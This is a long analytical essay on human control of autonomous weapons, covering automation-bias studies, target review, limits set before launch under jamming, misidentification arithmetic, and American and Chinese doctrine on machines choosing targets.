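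Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to decisions about killing. In two experiments, 558 people briefly saw images and decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. They had no chance to learn that the advice was worthless, whereas a trained crew might discover a machine's weaknesses over months.

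Kane and Chaudhry worry that generative AI will make the problem worse because its recommendations are articulate and come with precise coordinates. They also warn that operators who don't know when a model fails may instead stop trusting it and work around it. There is no reliable estimate of how large either effect is among trained targeting staff in combat.

### What would be a fair comparison?

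Defenders of autonomous weapons object that critics compare machines with an ideal operator, when real operators get frightened and tired. The Vincennes case supports this objection, since a machine won't misread an altitude out of fear. But frightened crews don't all make the same mistake at once, as weapons that share a faulty rule can.

A fair test would give the same cases and the same time to decide to people alone, machines alone and people working with machines. The cases would include decoys, broken transponders and civilians as well as easy targets. The test would have to count failures to attack real threats as well as attacks on the wrong target, because a crew that never fires would avoid shooting down an airliner but could lose its ship.

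Patriot's error rate in the 2003 Iraq campaign depends heavily on the denominator. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Its two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. If an enemy had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 per cent of its engagements would have been wrong. The same system can seem far more reliable in a war with more missiles, so results from Iraq don't transfer directly to a war with China or Russia.

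Human review should be judged by both the errors it catches and the valid targets it rejects. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 are wrong. Reviewers with fresh information catch 16 of these, while reviewers who see only the file that produced the errors catch two. If either group also rejects 5 per cent of the 980 valid targets, the force gives up 49 legitimate attacks. Preventing 16 wrongful attacks may well justify that loss, but preventing two is a much weaker reason to accept the delay review causes.

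Nobody can make this comparison for the Iran campaign from public information. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steven Feldstein asked to what extent the Pentagon was collecting data and checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general had reported in May that funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended and that a senior committee overseeing the work had stopped meeting.

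### When approval is more than a formality

At the hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. DiNapoli has a similar complaint about the phrase "in the loop", which sets no minimum quality for a person's involvement. It covers both someone who clicks "approve" after two seconds and someone who spends an hour checking the target.

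*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, offers a stricter definition. It counts human involvement as meaningful if people can keep understanding, challenging and overriding a system's outputs, either at the point of decision or earlier, through the system's design. It adds that software may narrow the options before anyone reviews them. A reviewer who can reject any target on a list still can't see which targets the software left off, or how it would have ranked the targets with better data. The essay proposes a model of command without testing it, but the cases and experiments suggest five conditions for approval to have real value.

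Reviewers need enough time to answer the question in front of them, but time alone doesn't help if they have no reason to look further. The Patriot crew had a minute, which was too short to contact another unit and learn much from it. The site at Minab had been a school for years, and a few more minutes with current imagery might have been enough to recognize it.

The reviewer also needs information from a different source than the recommendation. A second person looking at the same screen may help little. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone. Carlson, whose crew had their own radar on another ship, reached a different judgment from Rogers. Software can provide some independent checks. Feldstein suggested using AI to verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images. After Minab,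 Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

Training has to include cases where the machine is wrong, because a crew that has only seen correct classifications learns that checking is wasted effort. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that staff who work with targeting systems need specialised training. Crews would need to practise on failures of the particular system they use, under realistic time pressure.

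The reviewer must have the authority to refuse and some protection after refusing. Jackson could resist an order at Pristina because he had high rank and his own government's support. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target could only raise his concerns with colleagues. Junior officers will learn to approve targets if their commanders question every rejection but no approvals.

Finally, reviewers need a manageable number of cases. On the first day of the Iran war, the Pentagon's few remaining civilian-harm specialists could not have examined each target closely. They could have reviewed the fixed targets in advance, or started with those near schools and hospitals, but only if the targeting data showed where the schools were.

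A military could test whether its reviewers meet these conditions. A low rejection rate proves little, because the targets may be good or the reviewers may be approving everything. In exercises, trainers could plant known errors in the target list, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch at different workloads. In real operations, the logs that Annett and Giordano recommend could record how long each review took and what information the reviewer opened. If reviewers caught most of the planted errors at 50 targets a day and almost none at 500, a commander would know roughly how many targets to give them.

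## What human control remains once communications are lost

Even a reviewer with good information and plenty of time cannot stop an attack without a working link. When jamming cuts the link, supervision ends, but the decisions people made before launch still apply. They have already chosen what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. They have also set the confidence score its software must reach before an attack and programmed what it does if it loses contact. A good deal of human control survives if those choices suit the conditions the weapon encounters, but nobody can change them if they don't.

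### Limits set before launch

The commander who sends 40 drones against missile launchers in a valley can limit the drones in several ways, but each limit lets some launchers escape.

The target class is the kind of object the drones may attack. A narrow class, such as one model of launcher, keeps them from attacking buses and lorries. But the drones will then fly past anything outside the class, including the command vehicle that directs the launchers. An enemy who works out what the class includes can also disguise a launcher as something outside it.

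The area limit keeps the drones out of the next town. But launchers move, and doubling the time since the last sighting quadruples the area to be searched. The limit also depends on accurate navigation. If spoofing pushes a drone 3 km off course, it may search the wrong valley while its software still places it inside the boundary.

A time limit ends the attack before the situation has changed much. But a drone allowed to search for only 20 minutes will miss a launcher that leaves its tunnel after 30, so the commander will need more drones to keep watch.

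For a drone that destroys itself on impact, the number launched is the maximum number of attacks. An uncrewed boat with a dozen missiles needs a software cap on the number of attacks. A cap limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't make any single attack more accurate. If the boat reaches its cap by hitting the wrong things, the launchers it was meant to destroy will still be there.

Raising the confidence score required for an attack means a weapon hits fewer lorries by mistake but overlooks more launchers. This threshold works best when the battlefield resembles the training data. In the Modern War Institute collection, Jules Hurst gives the example of a Google algorithm that easily identified vehicles on a road but failed badly once they were flipped over; overturned vehicles are common on battlefields.

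Under the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Without a communications link, it can only end the engagement. The 2012 version required only the time limit. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intended a day-long search of 10,000 square kilometres would still meet this requirement.

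### What the weapon does when it loses contact

| Default behaviour | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Attacks out of contact, and loss of the drone | Up to half the drone's reach, and every attack the enemy manages to jam |
| Loiter until the link returns | Attacks out of contact | Battery life, and more time exposed to enemy fire |
| Ditch or self-destruct | Later attacks, and capture of a working drone | The drone, and possibly the safety of people below |
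| Continue to a target a person has chosen | Selection of a new target by the machine | The chance to abort |
| Continue searching within the limits | Escape of targets behind a jammer | Human approval of the target, and the chance to abort |

The enemy decides when to start jamming, and so has some control over when the drones switch to their default behaviour for lost contact. If the drones go home whenever they lose contact, a good jammer is a complete defence. If they continue searching, jamming protects the launchers much less, and it also stops anyone from calling the drones off a refugee column.

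Designers also have to decide how long an interruption must last before the link counts as lost. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 55 metres in two seconds, and aborting after so short a gap would waste many attacks. In five minutes it covers more than 8 km, and if it keeps searching and attacking during that time, it does so without human supervision.

Rules for weapons cut off from human control are older than drones. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines banned free-floating contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and engage new targets if communications failed.

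The 2023 text has no such clause. The change may matter less than it seems, because a drone designed to pick new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode. Scharre points out that a weapon with such a mode now needs review, although some defensive weapons are exempt from approval by senior officials. But the old clause gave engineers a plain rule, while the new text lists jamming, lost communications and decoys among the causes of failure and calls for designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". This standard doesn't require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

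### Fifty launchers among a thousand vehicles

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the valley holds 50 launchers and 950 other vehicles. The software finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore makes about 48 correct identifications and 19 wrong ones, so 29 per cent are wrong. In general:

share wrong = (other vehicles × false-flag rate) ÷ (other vehicles × false-flag rate + launchers × detection rate)

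Now suppose people start to flee a nearby town and other traffic triples to 2,850 vehicles. The same software still flags 48 launchers, but it now also flags 57 other vehicles, so 54 per cent of its identifications are wrong. If each of the 40 drones attacked a flagged vehicle at random, about 22 would hit a vehicle that wasn't a launcher, up from 11.

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same accuracy for both situations. If testers count every vehicle the software classifies correctly, including the lorries it rightly ignores, it scores about 98 per cent both before and after the traffic grows. This score is almost useless for predicting how many attacks will go wrong, because that depends on what else is in the valley.

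The formula multiplies the false-flag rate by the number of other vehicles. Keeping nine-tenths of the other traffic out of the valley therefore prevents as many wrong identifications as cutting the software's false-flag rate by the same proportion. An intelligence officer who knows that the road is closed, or that the harvest has begun and will soon fill it with farm vehicles, may do more to prevent bad attacks than any improvement in the software.

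Requiring a higher confidence score would reduce mistaken identifications, but the drones would find fewer launchers. Suppose this cuts the false-flag rate to 0.2 per cent but finds only 70 per cent of the launchers. With the original traffic, the software flags 35 launchers and about two other vehicles, so 5 per cent of identifications are wrong. With triple the traffic, 14 per cent are wrong. In both cases, the drones overlook 12 or 13 launchers that they would otherwise have found, and those launchers can still fire.

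### How an authorisation ages

The commander's decision to authorise an attack on a valley with 950 other vehicles in it may have been sound when she made it, but she might not have authorised the same attack under the conditions there when the drones arrive. Targets leaving the valley can increase the share of wrong identifications, as can traffic entering it. If half the launchers drive away and the other traffic stays the same, 44 per cent of identifications are wrong.

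Widening the area to allow for the launchers' movement only partly makes up for old information, because it also makes the attack less accurate. If the commander quadruples the area and traffic is equally dense throughout, the drones will search among 3,800 other vehicles for the same 50 launchers, and 62 per cent of identifications will be wrong.

No single expiry time suits every mission, since traffic on a mountain track may hardly change in a day while a road out of a besieged city can fill within an hour. Planners could instead program the drones to check the assumption behind the order. If the planners expected 950 other vehicles, the drones could count the traffic first and call off the attack if they found more than 1,500. But the enemy could protect the launchers by sending lorries down the road, and the count would rely on much the same software as the attack.

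The approval of the weapon itself can also become outdated, though more slowly. The Department of Defense requires a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially from what officials approved. The deputy secretary may waive this review in cases of urgent military need. According to CSIS, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 also orders an annual review of the directive. These reviews might catch an enemy's new camouflage before the next campaign if someone is watching for it, but they do not help a commander whose information is two hours old.

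Military AI systems may not be continuously monitored after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials building ten military AI weapons and tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey is weak evidence about the whole department because the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

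### What no limit can replace

Nobody can recall a weapon that is out of contact, but a short limit on how long it can operate is a fair substitute if a ceasefire comes with notice. In 1918 the delegates signed the armistice soon after 5 a.m. on 11 November, and it took effect at 11 a.m. A modern army with nearly six hours' warning could stop launching, and drones limited to an hour would have finished long before the deadline. A weapon that lies in wait for weeks would still be dangerous after the ceasefire began. A time limit is also little use when a government wants to stop an attack immediately, perhaps because it has just learned that the target is a school.

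Surrender is another problem. A drone with orders to attack launchers may still attack one whose crew have climbed out with their hands up. Restricting the target class to equipment reduces the danger, because a crew can abandon a vehicle and run. If the target class is soldiers on foot, they can't escape this way, and their lives depend on whether the software can recognise surrender.

A fault in shared software may affect all 40 drones. Suppose the 19 wrongly flagged vehicles are all milk tankers of the same make, which the software always mistakes for launchers. An operator who watched the first tanker burn could stop the other drones, but without a link they would keep making the same mistake. Hurst compares a human driver, who would stop after hitting a pedestrian, with a self-driving car, which might keep going because its software has no general understanding that something has gone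 wrong.

Cowen and Williams call automation brittle if it fails suddenly and without warning. Their remedy is "graceful degradation", in which a system in trouble reduces its own automation and alerts its supervisor. They describe an uncrewed boat that increases its engine thrust to make up for a propeller fouled by seaweed. The boat should inform its operator, who might otherwise learn of the problem only when the engine could no longer compensate. If the boat has lost communications, it can still reduce its automation but can't alert its operator.

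The Department of Defense requires developers of autonomous weapons that need senior review to show, before fielding, that they can reprogram the weapons quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming can protect people from the next batch of drones but not from those already out of contact. A commander with 40 drones could launch five, check satellite images to see what they hit, and only then send the other 35. She would lose surprise, and the launchers she is targeting might be moved during the delay.

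Enemy decoys can also go unnoticed. Suppose the enemy puts 100 decoys in the valley and the software flags 95 of them. Of 40 drones attacking flagged objects at random, about 12 would hit real launchers, compared with 29 without the decoys. The number hitting other vehicles, such as lorries, would also fall, from about 11 to 5. With communications intact, an operator might notice that the burning "launchers" were made of wood and redirect the remaining drones. In this case the loss of human judgment harms the attacker more than it harms civilians.

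### Cut-off soldiers and cut-off machines

Armies have always sent people beyond the reach of their commanders. Under mission command, a commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to decide how. They act on this explanation, called the commander's intent, when they lose contact or the original plan no longer fits. Perhaps a drone that loses contact could also act on its commander's intent.

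In the Modern War Institute collection, Matthew Corbett describes a unit that launches small drones to find enemy systems for its artillery, only for jamming to soon cut them off. He proposes that the drones then fall back on "key tasks" that the unit programmed before launch. They would fly in turn to the areas where planners expect targets and compare what their cameras detect with a list of the most valuable enemy systems. If satellite navigation failed, they would estimate their position from motion sensors and the terrain.

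When a drone finds something on the list, it calculates the coordinates and flies back towards where it lost contact, then on towards its operator. Once the link returns, it reports the target and receives new orders. The drone may carry a weapon, but in this scenario it doesn't fire. Corbett thinks the necessary technologies exist, though no single military drone yet combines them.

The proposal keeps a person's decision in the attack, which delays the attack. A drone that finds a launcher 15 km beyond the point where it lost its link needs nine minutes to fly back to that point at 100 km/h. That delay is acceptable if the launcher stays for half an hour but too long if it leaves after five minutes. Corbett's design could also support attacks out of contact, because destroying a target could be one of the key tasks. He notes that existing policy on autonomous weapons would then apply.

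Corbett's scenario is a sensible use of a drone, but it leaves out most of what makes mission command work. He concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part of the commander's intent to turn into machine instructions. But a good subordinate may have to abandon those tasks. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to destroy launchers so that a convoy can pass. If he sees that the convoy has turned back and the launchers are now parked beside a hospital, he can hold his fire because he knows why he was sent, whereas a drone that has only the task will attack.

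Even with the commander's purpose programmed into it, the drone would still have to recognise the convoy, work out that it had turned back and conclude that the attack no longer served any purpose. More capable AI might manage some of this, but the commander would then have to predict how it would interpret her purpose. That is much harder to test than whether the AI can recognise a launcher.

Lieutenants also differ from one another, so forty of them are unlikely to all mistake the same milk tanker for a launcher. One who makes that mistake may see the wreckage and warn the others. Lieutenants know they may have to account for their actions at a court martial, and their commander has usually trained with them and knows which ones are rash.

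Soldiers who lose communications can be slower than machines to stop fighting. A drone with a 40-minute battery has to stop when the battery runs out. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, 29 years after Japan's surrender, because he thought the leaflets announcing it were an enemy trick. He and his companions killed around 30 people. He gave up only after his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of his orders.

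### Open sea, air defence and cities

Advance limits work best where there are few civilians, the targets look distinctive and the scene changes slowly. Parts of the open ocean come close to meeting these conditions. If 10,000 square kilometres of sea held five warships and 20 merchant vessels, and the software had the same error rates as before, about 8 per cent of its identifications would be wrong. Ships take hours to cross such an area, so the authorisation goes out of date slowly, and a government can warn merchant shipping to stay out.

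Near a busy port with 300 merchant vessels, the share of wrong identifications rises to 56 per cent. Much of the sea around Taiwan would be closer to this case, at least until merchant ships fled. A single error can kill hundreds of people on a ferry or bring a neutral country into the war. Hurst expects that many countries would not use a naval mine that relied on an algorithm to tell warships from civilian vessels unless its error rate were exceedingly small. He doubts that even extensive testing could predict that rate in all circumstances.

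Limits set in advance suit air defence for a different reason. A rule that the system may engage only objects travelling faster than 1,000 metres per second excludes every airliner, however many are in the sky. The attack is over within minutes, so the authorisation has little time to become outdated. But the same rule also excludes cruise missiles and slow attack drones, and lowering the minimum speed enough to include a Shahed would also include light aircraft and helicopters.

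A ship's crew can also shut down the gun on their own deck without a radio link, but this safeguard has weakened. Scharre explains that the 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior approval only if people were on the spot and could physically switch them off. The 2023 text extends the exemption to remotely supervised weapons, including those that defend uncrewed vessels. If jamming cuts the link to a gun on an uncrewed ship, nobody is aboard to switch it off. The directive defines a supervised weapon by its design and doesn't state whether such a gun may keep firing after it loses contact with its supervisor.

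Cities are the hardest case. A few square kilometres can hold 20,000 vehicles, and if 50 of them are launchers, 89 per cent of the software's identifications would be wrong. Even with the stricter confidence score, more than half would be wrong. A tighter area limit helps little when civilians live on every street, and fighters may use the same cars and vans as their neighbours. A commander who expects to lose the link over a city can send a weapon against a building or vehicle that a person has already chosen, or use a drone like Corbett's that returns to report.

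She might treat an evacuated district more like the valley, with few vehicles on the roads other than the enemy's. But someone has to know that the civilians have left. After an evacuation order, old and sick people often stay behind in cellars, where a drone's camera can't see them.

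## What American, Chinese and Russian doctrine say about machines choosing targets

A commander can send drones to search a valley while they are out of contact only if her military allows it. An official text can require commanders to let weapons choose targets, permit it, or only predict that they will have to one day. News reports often mistake the prediction for permission. The main public texts of the United States, China and Russia do not require commanders to let weapons choose targets. The United States permits autonomous weapons that pass a review, while China and Russia have published definitions and principles that leave room for many such weapons. All three governments expect war to become more automated.

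Outsiders also can't read the current American targeting doctrine or the Chinese regulations for joint operations. They have to rely on journalists for the American doctrine and on textbooks and articles for the Chinese regulations.

### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then ran its office in charge of emerging capabilities, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and that the new version was not a major change in policy, according to Breaking Defense.

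The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A drone that hunts missile launchers by itself can satisfy this rule if people can decide where and when to send it and what it may attack. The directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, but neither rule requires a person to approve each target.

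The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship and a drone over a city shouldn't have to pass the same test. But it leaves outsiders with no fixed standard for judging whether a weapon complies.

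The review is a firmer constraint. Before a contractor can begin formal development of the launcher-hunting drone, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

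Officials review the drone a second time before units receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check how the drone performed in realistic tests that included enemy countermeasures, whether its crews have adequate training, and whether someone will monitor it for new problems.

These reviews depend on the quality of testing, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, AI in weapons should also follow the department's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ reports that in the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten military AI projects, four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets. Alissa Czyz, who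 directed the survey, said the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

### Exemptions, waivers and lost links

The directive exempts the supervised defensive weapons already described from the senior review. It also exempts autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers, and semi-autonomous weapons without any mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

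The word "intended" makes the exemption depend on how officials plan to use a weapon, so two drones with identical software may be treated differently. Suppose a drone's computer could choose targets. If its manufacturer and the Army intend it to attack only what an operator has selected, it may qualify for the exemption. If the Army means to use its autonomous mode, even occasionally, it needs the review.

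The directive makes combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover without approval. A unit that switched its drones to choosing targets during a battle would break this rule, but detecting the breach would depend on the unit's own chain of command.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. On the eve of a war, a request from one official and the deputy secretary's approval could therefore replace both reviews. The rule on human judgment and the law of war would still apply. A legislative provision archived by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, sets out a duty for the secretary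 of defense to give notice of such waivers.

The directive's main rule for lost communications is that a weapon that can't stay within the commander's limits must stop or ask an operator. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody can deactivate a drone that has lost its link, so its designers would have to make it detect its own mistakes and shut itself down. The directive doesn't explain how the principle applies to a weapon whose communications are jammed.

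American officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official cites it to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further human intervention and sets out how to get them approved.

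The official may have been describing current practice. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied it. An official came close to a denial in a statement to Bloomberg, carried by NDTV, saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement does not cover older automatic guns, which select incoming missiles by themselves without what most people would now call AI. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish which weapons it has approved.

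### The unreleased targeting doctrine

The revised joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 is unclassified, but the public knows its contents only through the Bloomberg journalists who read it.

The revision includes a new chapter on the future of targeting, which says that future war "may require" completely autonomous systems because of the speed of the fighting and adversaries' advances in AI. This is a prediction and does not give commanders permission to use such weapons. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to anyone who wanted to build one.

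The doctrine also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would put a person on the loop, which is a smaller change than complete autonomy. The "actions" might also be something other than attacks, such as moving a surveillance drone to get a better look at a target. Without the surrounding pages, outsiders can't tell which kind of action the phrase means.

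Other passages warn against trusting the software too much. The military must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says automation is no replacement for human thinking. The document acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for the attacks in their area whatever tools they use.

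The quoted sentences support the conclusion that the Joint Staff now considers complete autonomy likely enough to write about in official doctrine. This matters because officers base training and equipment plans on doctrine. Bloomberg goes further than the sentences support when it calls the doctrine the most explicit indication so far of the Pentagon's focus on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and war games, so the idea probably did not begin with the war in Iran.

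### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September.

The order doesn't specify whether the new directive should be looser or stricter. Trump asked for "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", and for consistency with the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests a shorter review, but it also requires the national security agencies to adopt only controllable AI.

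The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Read literally, that would rule out a weapon that keeps selecting targets after jamming cuts its link, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The drafters probably had AI software in general in mind and may not have considered this case. The Pentagon could also argue that a weapon is controllable by design if it can receive corrections whenever it has a link. But officials who want the new directive to permit more autonomy under jamming will have to deal with this definition. A classified annex, due within the same 90 days, may address it.

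A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He argued that a hurried revision that weakened safeguards could lead autonomous weapons to kill American troops, allied troops or civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then withdraw permission to use their bases or airspace. He warned that an enemy could cause this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people.

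The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that the danger to friendly forces is real. A deliberately triggered incident is plausible, but Gallego gave no example. He asked the Pentagon six questions, including whether it had studied that possibility, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing such weapons had anyone assigned to analyse civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. He hadn't received any when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

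Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders do have reasons to avoid weapons that hit their own troops. But a reliable weapon can still choose its own targets, so his argument addresses the fear of accidents better than the demand for human judgment. Horowitz himself thought it could be useful for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

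A Senate committee had drafted such a law in June. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the judgment standard and the review process into law and require weapons to include ways for a person to intervene or terminate. Read literally, that last requirement is stricter than the directive for weapons that lose their communications links. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. An attempt to start debate on the wider defence bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, and Democrats cited the war in Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

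By early December 2026, three months after Trump's deadline, no new version of the directive was public. The Pentagon might have finished one and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to American policy. The new Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't change that. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is to build and sustain unmanned forces, with no mention of who selects their targets.

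### Chinese doctrine and Chinese articles

China's government publishes much less about how it would fight. Its defence white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) predicts that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese writers also call this "intelligentized" warfare, meaning war in which AI is central to reconnaissance, command and weapons. The white paper's prediction doesn't explain how much a weapon may decide.

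The closest Chinese equivalent to American joint doctrine is probably an outline for joint operations issued in November 2020 by the Central Military Commission, the top command of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Commission hasn't published the text, so foreign analysts rely on textbooks such as *Science of Military Strategy* (2020), from the PLA's National Defence University, and on articles by individual officers and academics. The textbooks are good evidence of what the PLA teaches its officers, but an article may show only what its author would like the PLA to do.

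Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND, an American research organisation, drew on Chinese military writing of this kind for *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). PLA authors describe modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, command posts, weapons and supply, more than between individual armies or fleets. In their view, a side wins by paralysing the enemy's system, so its early targets include data links and headquarters.

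This idea supports part of the American case for autonomy, because PLA planners intend to attack the links that operators would use to approve targets. It doesn't follow that the PLA will let its own weapons choose targets. The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power describes a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in the American system so that Chinese forces can strike them. In that role, AI would help commanders decide which weak points matter most, and a person could still approve every attack.

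Individuals have made bolder claims. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania described the views of Chen Hanghui, a researcher at a PLA army college. He expected combat to become too fast for people to keep up with, so they would have to leave decisions to machines. Frank Kendall made much the same argument while he held the far more senior post of secretary of the US Air Force. Neither prediction was in itself policy.

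Other Chinese specialists are more cautious. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2016 to 2022. Many of their authors doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war, and worried about the PLA's data, networks and testing. Some may have changed their minds, since AI has improved a great deal since 2022. But the review is still a reason not to treat the most enthusiastic Chinese article as China's plan.

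The PLA also has a strong tradition of central control. The Communist Party insists on absolute authority over the armed forces, and Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about officers who can't assess a situation, grasp their superiors' intentions or make decisions. The implications for autonomous weapons are unclear. Leaders who dislike initiative in junior officers might dislike it even more in a drone that nobody can contact, but they might also trust software that follows a plan from headquarters more than they trust those officers.

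China's firmest limit on military AI may apply to commanding a campaign rather than choosing targets. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a National Defence University college had built an AI that acted as supreme commander in computerised war games. They kept it in the laboratory because under Chinese rules only the party can command the forces. This suggests reluctance to let AI run a campaign, but the party could keep that rule and still let a drone choose one launcher among several.

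### What China counts as unacceptable

China's clearest statement on autonomous weapons is a paper it gave to a UN meeting in 2022, which separates unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones. The paper lists the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention or control during the entire task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills or injures regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
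5. It learns by itself and may develop abilities that people did not expect.

On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition. Very few would, because no general wants a weapon that attacks regardless of target and can never be switched off. China has told the UN that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but with a definition this narrow, the ban might not affect any weapon that a military wants to buy.

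The American directive would class the 40 drones hunting launchers in a valley as autonomous weapons, but they are not unacceptable under the Chinese definition. Although they are lethal and nobody can call them off after jamming cuts their link, they attack only objects that match a description, they stop at a set time, and their software doesn't change during the mission.

Drones that have lost their link don't clearly qualify as acceptable either. China's paper allows acceptable weapons a high degree of autonomy, but they must always remain under human control and people must be able to suspend them at any time, a condition these drones fail. The paper has no category for weapons whose limits are set in advance but which people can't control afterward, the kind that would be most useful in a war with heavy jamming. Chinese officials could defend such a weapon on the grounds that it doesn't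 meet the paper's definition of unacceptable, while critics could object that it doesn't meet the definition of acceptable.

### Chinese weapons and exercises

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. The display gave almost no information about how these weapons select targets, and some of them may have been models rather than working weapons.

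Tests are more informative. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones that divided tasks among themselves. One person can't watch 200 video feeds, so in an attack the soldier would have to approve targets in groups or let the drones choose some of them. The broadcast didn't reveal which method the PLA would use in combat, and it may have been partly for show.

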